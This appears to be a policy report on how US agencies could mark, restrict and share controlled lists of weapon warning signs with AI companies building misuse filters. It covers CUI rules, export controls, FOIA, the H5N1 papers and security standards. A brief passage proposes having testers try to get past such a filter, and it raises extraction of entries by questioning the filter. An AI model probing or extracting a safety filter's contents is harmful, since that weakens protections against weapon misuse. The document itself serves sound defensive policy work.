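An agency can publish the names of items on a list while controlling technical information about them. The Department of Commerce's Commerce Control List, which sets out civilian goods and technology subject to export controls, names dozens of microbes. The list is public because exporters need to read it to comply. The controls also cover technology related to the microbes, so a company may need a licence to send unpublished technical information about one of them abroad.

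The Corson panel thought that published basic science rarely had a direct military use, and that the critical knowledge was the "recipe", the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a product. The panel also wanted the government to shorten its Militarily Critical Technologies List drastically, partly by removing components that were not sensitive in themselves. By this standard, an agency could publish the names of dangerous materials and control the entries that show how to combine or process them.

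A list of names alone is a poor filter for risky research, though. In March 2012 the government published a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning biological research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. It covered 15 named pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that it was funding or conducting 785 projects with the named agents, and judged ten of them (1.3%) to be of concern.

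The NIH could publish such a broad list because its staff had time to look at each project. As with the Alder lock, a chatbot company would need the more detailed entries to do the sorting, and an agency would want to control those entries. Several speakers told the National Academies committee that, even with the experiment types added, the policy covered harmless work on the named agents and missed risky work on others.

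An agency that controls a list's details can still publish some information on how well the list works, such as how often it leads a filter to flag harmless conversations. This would restore some of the scrutiny that control takes away. GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that more could similarly be published about the government's reviews of risky pathogen research. The Department of Health and Human Services did not always share key information about these reviews with the public, and some of its officials told GAO that they supported sharing general information.

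### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The US government once tried to publish the conclusions of two scientific papers while giving the details only to qualified readers. The papers concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. The NIH had funded groups led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Each group produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The NIH did not realise that the results could be misused until Kawaoka had sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier had sent his to *Science*.

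The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers in autumn 2011. Paul Keim, its acting chair, later told the U.S. Senate that the members unanimously opposed full publication but disagreed about the alternative, with most favouring redacted versions. They wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so that health agencies could prepare, but did not want to publish the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work.

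On December 20, 2011, the NIH announced the recommendation and said the government was working on a system for giving the details securely to people with a legitimate need. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the statement. The government had no authority over the journals and could only ask them to comply. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government built the system. In January the researchers and other flu scientists began a 60-day pause in this type of work, which eventually lasted a year.

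In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss what to do. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They then considered who would qualify for the details, which organisation would decide, how to send the details securely, and whether so many readers could keep them secret. The laboratories that needed the information were scattered around the world, and nobody had a practical answer.

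Redaction might not have worked even with a secure channel. The research methods were already in wide use, and some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed.

Fundamental research is exempt from export controls only if the researchers share it openly, so when the two groups agreed to limited distribution, their unpublished work became subject to American and Dutch controls. WRVO (2012), a public radio station, reported that the advisory board needed special export licences from both governments to meet and reconsider its decision. Under an international agreement, countries also share flu virus samples and receive benefits from the research in return. Countries that had supplied samples might have seen restricted results as a breach and stopped sharing.

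The Geneva group preferred full publication after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. It concluded that redacting these two papers was not viable because health agencies needed the results urgently and a channel for sharing the redacted details would take too long to set up. CIDRAP (2012), an infectious disease news service, reported that Keim was disappointed that the group opposed redacted publication.

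The advisory board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of the two papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. Kawaoka had worked with a hybrid based on a less dangerous strain, whereas Fouchier had modified H5N1 itself.

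The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse of the research in the near term, since neither appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also saw more benefit for monitoring the virus in the wild, and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus and that the benefits would come slowly, if at all. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, also opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. He told the Senate that monitoring systems analysed few genetic sequences in real time, and that officials would cull infected birds whatever mutations the virus had. If he was right, many of the proposed recipients could not yet have used the details.

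Keim thought a classified briefing greatly influenced the vote. It gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse and that refusing to publish would probably have undesirable political consequences. The supporting evidence was classified at a higher level, so members had to take the assessment largely on faith. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, criticised the briefing and the choice of witnesses in a confidential letter, which leaked. Keim agreed that the main witnesses were biased, because they were the researchers themselves and a collaborator, but he thought the board had questioned them hard enough to allow for it.

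On April 20 the government accepted the board's advice, and both journals later published the papers. The editors of *Nature* decided not to redact key findings or restrict them to selected readers in future. Philip Campbell, the journal's editor, told the National Academies committee in 2016 that redaction prevents other scientists from checking and building on the work. He also doubted that a university or public health laboratory could keep the information confidential.

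Both the majority and minority on the advisory board had described a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive research with selected readers. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reported that the NIH was still trying to develop one after the votes. The 2012 policy on dual use research let agencies ask for voluntary redactions, but by 2017 no agency had reported using one as part of a plan to reduce risk.

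Controlled sharing may still work despite this case. The government did not own the papers it was trying to restrict, the scientists who wrote them wanted to publish, and the intended readers were in dozens of laboratories and many countries. With a risk-indicator list, specialists inside the government can write the entries, nobody's career depends on publication, and the first recipients may be a few companies in one country. But the case is good evidence against improvising, because the NIH announced its plan less than seven weeks after the CUI Registry opened and nearly five years before the detailed CUI regulation came into force. An agency with a list to share today already has rules on access and protection, though it still has to settle the export question before it promises the list to a company with foreign staff.

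### The objection that research should be either classified or free

Some scientists and officials object to having a category between secret and public. They rely mainly on National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and they may not restrict unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

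The directive drew on the Corson report but was stricter about unclassified restrictions. Corson's panel wanted to leave most university research free and classify a little of it, but also saw a small grey area in between. Research belonged there only if it met all four of the panel's conditions and did not warrant classification. Apart from the condition about other sources, these were:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
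- It had identifiable direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.

The panel suggested written agreements for such research. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on the project, and could take 60 days to read a manuscript and ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The government would also have to keep count of the restrictions it imposed. Reagan's directive did not adopt this middle course.

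One argument for a strict choice is that an official who classifies information must meet the tests in Executive Order 13526, whereas one who only asks a scientist to withhold something may never have to justify the request. Restrictions may also discourage good scientists from entering a field, which would weaken the country that imposes them. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive, including after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2010 a senior defence official, Ashton Carter, issued a memorandum nearly identical to one from 2008, and the Federation of American Scientists (2010) saw no obvious reason for the repetition. Perhaps some officials were still restricting unclassified research.

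The exception for statutes leaves room for some controls, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* soon after Reagan signed the directive, warned of a loophole. Unclassified controlled nuclear information fits within the exception, because Congress created that category. Other CUI categories may rest only on a regulation or a government-wide policy. An agency that used one of those to control the results of a university's fundamental research would find it hard to reconcile the decision with the directive.

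Imperiale and David Relman, of Stanford University, argued in a paper for the National Academies committee that some biological research falls into the grey area Corson's panel described. Imperiale pointed out that in 1985 the United States had a large technological lead, which has since shrunk. Others at the workshop drew the opposite conclusion, that American restrictions achieve less if other countries can now do and publish the same research, and that the government would do better to work on countermeasures.

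The grey area has also become harder to use. Corson's panel recommended against applying export controls to university research in this area. But under the rules the Congressional Research Service described in 2013, research loses its exemption from export controls if the government requires a security review before publication. A university that accepted the panel's 60-day review could therefore face the export restrictions the panel wanted to avoid.

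The best reply to the objection is that many lists are not fundamental research. The directive's definition excludes design, production and the use of products, the results of which are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. Specialists at a weapons laboratory who write a list of warning signs for a company's filter are helping to design a security product, and nobody would expect them to publish the list in a journal. A list doesn't fall outside the definition just because a government laboratory wrote it, since the directive also protects fundamental research at laboratories.

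Some projects contain both kinds of work. Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to study which kinds of question best distinguish weapon builders from students. The team would ordinarily publish its method and findings, so the directive protects them. If a weapons laboratory then uses the method to choose entries for a real filter, those entries are probably not fundamental research, and the agency can control them without restricting the university's paper.

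### How far to rely on secrecy

The Corson panel's doubts about secrecy may apply to a list even if the directive does not. The panel examined cases in which the United States had lost technology critical to its security, and the government showed it no documented case that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The losses came mainly through equipment sales, espionage, illegal trade and transfers through other countries. The panel contrasted "security through secrecy" with "security by accomplishment", the strategy of staying ahead through vigorous research. Its main example was the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s, which stimulated the American electronics and computer industries, and the country gained a great lead in both.

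This evidence is less reassuring for a list of warning signs. The panel was thinking of a rival state whose weapon designers were conservative and worked in such secrecy that new science reached them slowly. A lead in electronics might deter that state, but it would not stop a small group from releasing a pathogen. The panel was also especially concerned about recipes, and that concern applies to the most detailed entries on a list.

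The panel also observed that people rarely learn practical know-how from a document or a short conversation. They usually need to work alongside someone who has it. If so, a leaked list may help an attacker less than the agency fears. The company's engineers may also get less out of the list than intended unless a specialist can explain the entries.

A leak would do the most damage to a filter that works only while attackers don't know what it screens for. The company can test for this by giving the list to trusted testers and asking them to get past the filter. If the filter still blocks most of their attempts, the agency can share the list with more companies. If most attempts get through, the agency should keep the number of recipients small and have a replacement list ready.

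## Marking the list and setting the terms of sharing

Before an agency sends a controlled list to a company, it has to find a category in the CUI Registry that covers the list, designate and mark the list, decide who may receive it, and set a date or event for the controls to end. It should also sign an agreement with the company. Most of these steps are quick, but finding a category may take longer. If no category fits, the agency can't control the list.

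### Finding a category

The Registry's categories are based on laws, so an official has to choose among them by what the entries contain. Entries about the security of nuclear sites may be unclassified controlled nuclear information. Export Controlled covers technology whose export could harm national security or help weapons spread, and it might suit entries about processing dangerous materials. Controlled Technical Information covers technical information with a military or space use. A broad list may need several categories.

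If no CUI category fits the list, Part 2002, as published in the eCFR, doesn't let the agency restrict it, because agencies may restrict unclassified information only in ways the CUI programme permits. An official therefore can't go back to marking the list "For Official Use Only", or achieve the same result with a confidentiality clause in a contract.

The agency can look for a law missing from the Registry and submit it to ISOO, or it can seek a new authority. ISOO's Notice 2026-07, the September 2026 guidance on running a CUI programme, gives an OMB memorandum as an example of a government-wide policy, so the White House could supply a legal basis without waiting for Congress. ISOO's 2018 notices on establishing categories and provisional categories are still in effect.

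A company or private institute could instead write its own list and protect it by ordinary contract, but that list would lack anything that only the government's specialists know.

### Designating and marking

To designate the list, an official determines that it falls into a category and makes recipients aware of its status. Each page that contains CUI then carries the same banner, which can have three parts:

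- the word "CONTROLLED" or the letters "CUI";
- an abbreviation for the category, which only CUI Specified requires, though an agency can choose to require it for CUI Basic too;
- any dissemination control.

The banner "CUI//SP-EXPT//NOFORN" identifies export-controlled information that is CUI Specified and may not be shared with foreigners. The first page must also name the agency that designated the information. If the agency mails the list, it must leave CUI markings off the outside of the package.

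Part 2002 encourages agencies to mark each portion of a document separately. On a list of warning signs, a portion could be a single entry. An official who marks entries separately must mark the uncontrolled ones as well as the controlled ones. The company's engineers could then discuss the uncontrolled entries in ordinary documents and keep only the others in a protected system. But anyone who steals the list can see which entries the agency considers sensitive.

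### Limiting who may receive it

If the agency wants a narrower audience than the general tests for access allow, it must use a dissemination control from the Registry. These are the main ones:

| Marking | Who may receive the information | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| **FED ONLY** | Federal employees and members of the armed forces | Excludes the company |
| **FEDCON** | The same people, and contractors who need it for their contract | Admits a contractor, but perhaps not a company that has signed only a memorandum |
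| **NOCON** | Federal, state, local and tribal employees, but not contractors | Excludes contractors |
| **DL ONLY** | People or organisations on an attached list | Admits exactly those whom the agency names |
| **NOFORN** | US citizens only | Excludes foreign staff, even permanent residents |
| **REL TO** | The named countries or international organisations, as well as the United States | Lets the agency include chosen allies |
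| **DISPLAY ONLY** | Named foreign recipients, who may look at the information but not keep a copy | Suits a briefing better than a filter |

DL ONLY is probably the best marking for a list shared with a few AI companies. It lets the agency count the recipients and include a foreign engineer whose skills the project needs. NOFORN could exclude half the team meant to build the filter, though it may look safer.

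### Setting an end date

Under Part 2002, agencies are to give a decontrol date or event "where feasible", but Notice 2026-07 omits that phrase. Any holder must be able to foresee the event and verify it without special access or knowledge. "When the threat has passed" doesn't qualify, because a company can't verify it. In the invented example of the Alder lock, "when the manufacturer announces that it has replaced every lock" would qualify.

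Once the decontrol date arrives, holders can treat the information as decontrolled without asking anyone, so an agency that still needs the controls must act before then. This matters especially for weapons subjects, because a warning sign based on chemistry or physics can stay useful to an attacker for decades, whereas a software flaw may stop being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix. For such a list, the agency could set a distant date and review the entries every year, decontrolling those that have become common knowledge.

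### What an agreement must contain

Under section 2002.16, agencies should conclude a formal agreement with a company whenever feasible. It can be a contract, a grant, a licence or a memorandum of understanding, among other forms, and it must contain at least three provisions:

- The company will handle CUI according to Executive Order 13556, Part 2002 and the Registry.
- Misuse carries the penalties in the applicable laws, regulations or government-wide policies.
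- The company will report any failure to follow the handling rules to the agency that sent the information.

An agency may share CUI without an agreement if it can't obtain one and its mission requires it to share the information. It must then tell the company that the government strongly encourages the company to protect the information, and that the same protection should accompany any further sharing. Because this is only a request, a company that posts the list online hasn't broken an agreement, and the government can act against it only if some other law applies.

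Some categories of controlled unclassified information rest on laws that bind a company regardless of what it has signed. For example, wilfully violating the main export control statute for civilian technology can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

Part 2002 bars agreements from adding handling requirements that the order, the regulation or the Registry does not permit. An agency that wants to stop a company from passing on the list should therefore rely on a dissemination control such as DL ONLY, and use the agreement to explain how the control works. The rule protects companies from having to meet different requirements for every agency, but makes it harder to tailor terms to an unusual product such as an AI filter.

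### The September 2026 notices

ISOO's Notice 2026-07 contains a longer list of subjects for contracts. If a contract requires access to CUI, the agency must give the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government directly, specific guidance on:

- which government-supplied information is CUI;
- how to identify CUI that the contractor develops itself;
- how to challenge a designation;
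- training, and where to find it;
- access;
- marking;
- safeguarding;
- decontrol, and what to do with the information afterwards;
- reporting;
- self-inspection;
- how to report misuse;
- penalties for misuse.

The guidance on information the contractor develops may matter most for a filter. Engineers who work from a list will write test questions, notes and code, and they need to know which of these are CUI. The notice requires this guidance but leaves its content to the agency.

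The notice treats only contracts this way. A chatbot company that receives a list free of charge may well sign a memorandum instead, and only the three provisions in Part 2002 are compulsory for a memorandum. The twelve subjects would still be a useful checklist for the agency, because the company's engineers will have the same questions.

The notice also covers the agency's own conduct. The agency must inspect its CUI programme at least once a year, have a process for reporting and investigating misuse, and establish procedures for timely decontrol. It must also tell all authorised holders the outcome of a challenge, so if one company persuades the agency that an entry should not be CUI, the other recipients should hear of it too.

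Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, warned that prime contractors will have to reconcile instructions from different clauses and agency policies and turn them into accurate terms for subcontractors. The firm advised against blanket requirements that the prime contract does not support.

A standard clause would reduce this work. According to the National Law Review, the council that writes the government's purchasing rules proposed one in June 2026, together with a standard notice of CUI requirements. The proposal keeps the main structure of a version from January 2025. Like the twelve subjects, it would help most when the government is buying something.

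An agency that needs to share a list quickly may be able to postpone some of the requirements. ISOO's Notice 2026-08 covers three kinds of waiver. Two excuse an agency from marking information that would be excessively burdensome to mark, but only while the information stays inside the agency. The third, for exigent circumstances, can still apply when the agency shares information with a company. The notice limits it to extremely rare cases, such as a disaster or a critical need to share something immediately, and administrative burden is not a sufficient reason.

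Suppose specialists discover that a common household product can replace a controlled chemical in a weapon. The agency might justify waiving the marking requirement and sending companies an unmarked warning that night, though it would have to tell them the warning was CUI. It would then have 30 days to submit the waiver to ISOO, which publishes waivers on its website. Clark Hill advised companies to get the terms of any waiver in writing.

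### Foreign staff and export controls

A company can break export law without sending anything abroad. The Department of Commerce's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology that also has military uses. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, which export lawyers call a "deemed export". A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release.

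The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations apply a similar rule to technical data about military equipment. They are stricter about nationality because they count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. An engineer born in China who is now only a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the Commerce rules but as both Canadian and Chinese under the State Department's. The Department of Energy has separate rules for nuclear technology.

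In an invented team of twelve engineers in California, six are US citizens, two are permanent residents, one is a refugee, and three hold work visas and come from Canada, India and China. The Commerce and State Department rules do not treat permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, so nine engineers can read the list without an export licence. Sharing it with the other three may require one, depending on the technology and the country. A NOFORN marking would restrict the list to the six citizens.

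The Commerce rules treat information as controlled technology only if it is unpublished and necessary to develop, produce or use particular items, so not every entry on a list will qualify. "Questions about fermenters" is unlikely to, but an unpublished temperature for a production step might. The agency should decide which entries are controlled before it sends the list, since its specialists know where the entries came from. Otherwise, a company may exclude all its foreign staff out of caution or commit a violation through carelessness.

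A foreign engineer may therefore need an export licence even if the list has no NOFORN marking.

### Freedom of Information requests

A CUI marking does not exempt a document from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). When someone requests a list, the agency must decide from its content whether one of the act's exemptions applies. An agency also may not use FOIA as the legal authority for designating information as CUI.

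The danger of a list is not an exemption either. Agencies once relied on Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, to withhold material that might help people break the law. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State had asked for data on the storage of explosives at a nearby naval base. The Supreme Court held that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters such as hiring and employee relations, so the Navy could not use it to protect the data. An agency with a list of warning signs has to look elsewhere:

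- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute specifically protects. It is the most secure choice if such a statute exists, as it does for unclassified controlled nuclear information.
- **Exemption 7** covers certain records compiled for law enforcement. An agency can withhold investigative techniques, or guidelines whose release could help people evade the law, as well as information that could endanger someone's life. A list that the FBI compiled to find weapon builders might qualify. A science agency that wrote one for companies would have a weaker argument.
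- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government. It could protect the test results that a company sends back, but not entries that the agency wrote.
- **Exemption 5** covers internal deliberations. It could protect drafts and reviewers' comments, but probably not a finished list that the agency has sent to companies.

A list can therefore qualify as CUI without being exempt from release under FOIA. An OMB memorandum could provide the basis for a CUI category, but Exemption 3 requires a statute. A list in such a category might be CUI in every company's files and still be available to anyone who requests it from the agency. Officials should check the exemptions before they share a list, and if none applies, they should assume the list may become public.

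The agency must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a requester might receive the topics with the details blacked out. As with a deleted entry, the size and position of the gaps could reveal which topics the specialists know most about.

### Whether agencies overuse the category

Contractors complain that officials mark too much as CUI and do so inconsistently. The available figures say more about the second complaint. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 82 departments and agencies reported on their own progress:

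| Requirement | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical security | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Information systems | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The policies were due by December 31, 2020. ISOO attributed much of the delay to the pandemic and to a White House review, begun in June 2022, that might have led to the executive order being replaced. Many agencies slowed or stopped their work while they waited for the outcome.

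The departments of Energy, Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security, which might all hold useful lists, had completed their CUI policies. The Department of Health and Human Services, whose scientists know a great deal about dangerous pathogens, expected to finish its policy at the end of 2024. Several others gave dates in 2025, so the proportion of agencies with complete policies has probably risen. However, a complete policy does not mean that everyone follows it. UCOR moved to CUI markings in 2026, long after the Department of Energy had reported its policy complete.

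These figures may also be incomplete. The National Archives inspector general's *Information Security Oversight Office Performance Audit* (2024) found that ISOO had not carried out all its responsibilities for the CUI programme or fully documented its controls over data collection. The auditors warned that ISOO might struggle to ensure that every agency reports and that the results are accurate.

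None of this shows how many documents carry a CUI marking they should not have. Measuring overuse would require checking a sample of marked documents against the laws behind their categories. ISOO does something similar for classified documents. In fiscal 2024, its inspectors reviewed 161 at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%, most often a missing list of sources. Poor marking therefore also occurs outside CUI, and abolishing the category would not eliminate it.

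Michael Thomas, ISOO's director, has defended the programme by arguing that consistent markings tied to security standards are better than the old labels, ClearanceJobs reported. He has a point, because a company that doubts a CUI marking can at least ask which law supports it, while the old label "Sensitive But Unclassified" might have had no law behind it.

The company can also challenge the marking. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give an expected timetable, let the company explain its reasons and name the official who will decide. The agency may not retaliate. Clark Hill recommended that contractors train staff to recognise doubtful markings and submit a documented challenge rather than remove the marking.

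There is little public evidence of how often companies challenge CUI markings, and they have reasons not to. Part 2002 requires a timely response but sets no number of days, and the company must keep protecting the information while it waits. Anonymity offers little protection if only five companies have the list and one has already complained about an entry. A company that hopes to receive the next update may not want to annoy the agency that writes it. The challenge procedure helps a recipient with a strong case, but it probably catches only a small share of marking errors.

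### Specimen terms for an invented list

The terms below apply to the Alder lock list after reviewers have cut it to entries such as "questions about cooling the lock well below freezing". An invented statute allows the Vault Security Office to control such information but does not specify how, so the list is CUI Basic.

Part 2002 treats a paraphrase of CUI as a re-use of it, and its definition of a document includes electronic data from which someone can obtain information, but it does not mention AI models. One term in the specimen therefore uses the test of whether a person could recover an entry from the finished product.

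**Marking.** CUI//DL ONLY. Controlled by: Vault Security Office.

**General duties.** The Company will handle the list according to Executive Order 13556, 32 CFR Part 2002 and the CUI Registry. Misuse is subject to the penalties in applicable laws, regulations and government-wide policies.

**Permitted use.** The Company may use the list to build, test and run a filter that detects attempts to defeat Alder locks. It may not use the list to train the chatbot that the filter protects.

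Only people on the attached dissemination list may see the entries. The Company may propose additional people, and the Office will answer within five working days. The Office has determined that the entries contain no export-controlled technology, so the dissemination list may include foreign staff.

The Company will not give the list to subsidiaries, suppliers or other AI companies unless the Office first adds that recipient to the dissemination list.

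Notes, test questions and code derived from the list are CUI if a reader could learn an entry from them. The filter is also CUI if a user could extract an entry by questioning it. Error rates and counts of flagged conversations are not CUI if they reveal no entry.

**Updates.** The Office will review the list every six months and send a complete replacement if anything changes. The Company will install the replacement within 30 days and destroy the old version. The Company will also tell the Office which entries flag many harmless conversations.

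**Incident notice.** The Company will report any failure to follow these terms. It will notify the Office within 24 hours of learning that someone outside the dissemination list may have seen an entry, even if the cause was an honest mistake. It will continue to protect the list after a leak.

**Challenges.** The Company may challenge the CUI status of any entry without losing access to the list or to updates.

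**Expiry.** This agreement lasts two years unless both parties renew it. The Company will destroy its copies of the list when the agreement ends. CUI controls end on January 1, 2032, or earlier if the manufacturer publicly announces that it has replaced every Alder lock. The end of controls does not authorise the Company to publish the list.

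## Protecting the list inside a company and its AI systems

A company that has agreed to the terms for the Alder lock list must keep the list on computers that meet a federal security standard, limit who can open it, and report any failures. It must also decide whether its engineers may put the list into an AI system and how to treat the filter they build from it.

### The security standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes Special Publication 800-171, the standard for protecting CUI on computers outside government. The current version, Revision 3, is *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). The standard binds a company only when an agency writes it into a contract or other agreement. For CUI Specified, the safeguards in the underlying law take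 precedence.

The standard mainly protects confidentiality. It is based on the controls that NIST recommends for federal systems of moderate sensitivity, but leaves out those that only the government could carry out, that don't directly protect confidentiality, or that duplicate others. For example, it omits most of the rules on recovering from breakdowns but retains those that keep backup copies secret.

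Revision 3 has 17 families of requirements, which fall roughly into five groups:

- **Users and staff:** access control, identification and authentication, awareness and training, personnel security.
- **Computers and networks:** configuration management, maintenance, system and communications protection, system and information integrity.
- **Buildings and storage:** physical protection, media protection.
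- **Detection and response:** audit and accountability, incident response.
- **Management:** planning, risk assessment, security assessment and monitoring, system and services acquisition, supply chain risk management.

Revision 2 had 110 requirements and Revision 3 has 97, according to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*. The new version is not necessarily easier to meet, because many of its requirements have several parts. ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents, counts 297 separate requirements within the 97, and 510 points for an assessor to check, up from 320 in Revision 2.

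Revision 3 also leaves some values blank, such as how long an account can sit unused before the company must disable it. The agency can fill these in, but if it doesn't, the company must. An agency that shares one list with five companies should set the values itself, or it may get five different levels of protection.

### One team with one list

The standard's requirements apply only to equipment that processes, stores or transmits CUI, or that protects such equipment. Suppose a chatbot company has 2,000 employees, and six of its engineers will work with the lock list. If the company kept the list on its main network, much of that network would have to meet the standard. Instead, it can put one server and six laptops behind their own firewall and leave everything else as it was.

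| Area | What the company must do | What this team does |
|---|---|---|
| **Access control** | Give each user only the access their work requires, and close accounts that nobody needs | Uses six named accounts and no shared password. An engineer who changes projects loses access the same day |
| **Logging** | Record privileged actions, such as creating an account, and separate duties that one person could abuse | Also records every time someone opens or copies the list. The engineer who grants access cannot edit the log |
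| **Encryption** | Use the types of encryption that the agency or company has specified; NIST recommends products validated against a federal standard | Encrypts the list on the server and whenever it travels to a laptop |
| **Incident reporting** | Report failures by the deadline in the contract or agreement | Reports a suspected disclosure within 24 hours, under the specimen terms |

The standard also lets a company set up a connection through which people can see information but not transfer it. The engineers could then read the list on screen without keeping copies on their laptops. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes a similar proposal for small suppliers, which two business owners made at a congressional hearing in November 2026. Suppliers would work in a secure online environment instead of each building a system to store the data.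 An agency with a list to share could host such an environment, which would help small companies and reduce the number of copies.

Ordinary CUI protection may not be enough for a list that foreign intelligence services want. GovWin IQ's *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* explains that NIST wrote a supplement, Special Publication 800-172, because the basic standard did not address advanced, persistent attackers who target critical programmes or especially valuable information. An agency that expects such attackers should consider the supplement before it shares the list.

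### Which rules apply to which company

Companies with defence contracts still have to follow Revision 2, although NIST replaced it in May 2024. The Department of Defense kept it in its contracts through a formal exception to its own purchasing rules. Civilian agencies have no standard clause yet, but the one proposed in June 2026 would require Revision 3. A company with defence and civilian contracts could then have to meet both revisions. If a company has signed only a memorandum, the memorandum should name the revision, because neither set of contract rules will determine which one applies.

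McDermott's *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, identifies two substantive differences between the June proposal and the January 2025 version it replaced. The earlier version gave contractors eight hours to report an incident involving CUI, while the new one gives them 72 hours from discovery, the same as in defence contracts. The new version also drops a clause on identifying and reporting possible CUI that would have applied even to contracts not expected to involve CUI.

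Under the proposal, a contractor that stored CUI with a cloud provider would have to choose one with security equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a government baseline for cloud services. The contractor would also have to impose the same duties on subcontractors that handled the information. The rules would apply to contracts of any value, including those for commercial services, but not to purchases of only off-the-shelf products.

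The public had until July 23 to comment. Starks (2026) reported in October, in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, that the rules were nearing completion. In early November he still described them as forthcoming.

The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has meanwhile reduced its checks on contractors. It uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether they meet the security standard. In Phase 1, which began in November 2025, most contractors that handle CUI assess themselves. Phase 2 would have required many of them to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended it on July 13, citing high costs, especially for small businesses, and a shortage of assessors.

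The suspension did not change the security requirements. Contractors must still meet Revision 2, assess themselves and report the results, and the government still inspects selected companies. On September 3 the department told its contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force reviewing the programme had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address its problems.

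Some contractors will need an outside assessment anyway, because the larger company that hires them requires it. In a survey by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

Estimates of the cost of compliance vary widely. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* reported that the Small Business Administration, which supported the suspension, put it at close to $600,000 for some companies. At the November hearing, Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, said it had received a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, for preparation, the outside assessment and any repairs needed to pass. Both figures come from people who want cheaper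 rules. Ending outside assessments would save only the cost of the assessments, and neither figure separates that from the cost of the security itself.

These sums would hardly matter to a large AI company, but they could keep a small one from accepting a list. In the model of persistent attackers, a few companies without the list can undo most of the benefit of sharing it. Lattie said the department's task force saw clearer marking as the best way to reduce the number of companies that face these costs. The agency can help by marking each entry separately.

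### Putting the list into an AI system

Engineers often use AI assistants to write code, and one building a filter may want to paste in part of the list. ISOO's Notice 2026-01 bars agency staff from entering classified information into unaccredited AI systems. It also bars them from entering CUI into an AI system connected to the internet, or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, unless the system meets the standards for protecting CUI.

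ISOO seems to have intended that, but the wording is unclear. One clause appears to be missing a "not". Taken literally, it would ban CUI from systems connected to environments "that meet the standards for protection of CUI". The notice also leaves some doubt about whether an internet-connected system can ever qualify.

The notice describes three types of system:

- An **open** system takes in new information and may change its behaviour as a result. One example is a chatbot that learns from its users. If an engineer typed in a list entry, the entry might influence what the chatbot later told someone else.
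- A **closed** system stays the same after deployment until its developers change it. A trained model with no updates, or only planned ones, is closed in this sense.
- A **one-way** system, which the notice calls "asymmetric", takes in outside information such as web pages, but does not use or spread what the user enters beyond the session or a boundary set by the administrator.

The notice doesn't state which types may receive CUI. It advises agencies to consult their technology, security and CUI staff about each system. An agency can't decide by type alone, because a closed system may still save every conversation on an unprotected server. An open system on an isolated network might be safer, provided that everyone who uses it is allowed to see the list.

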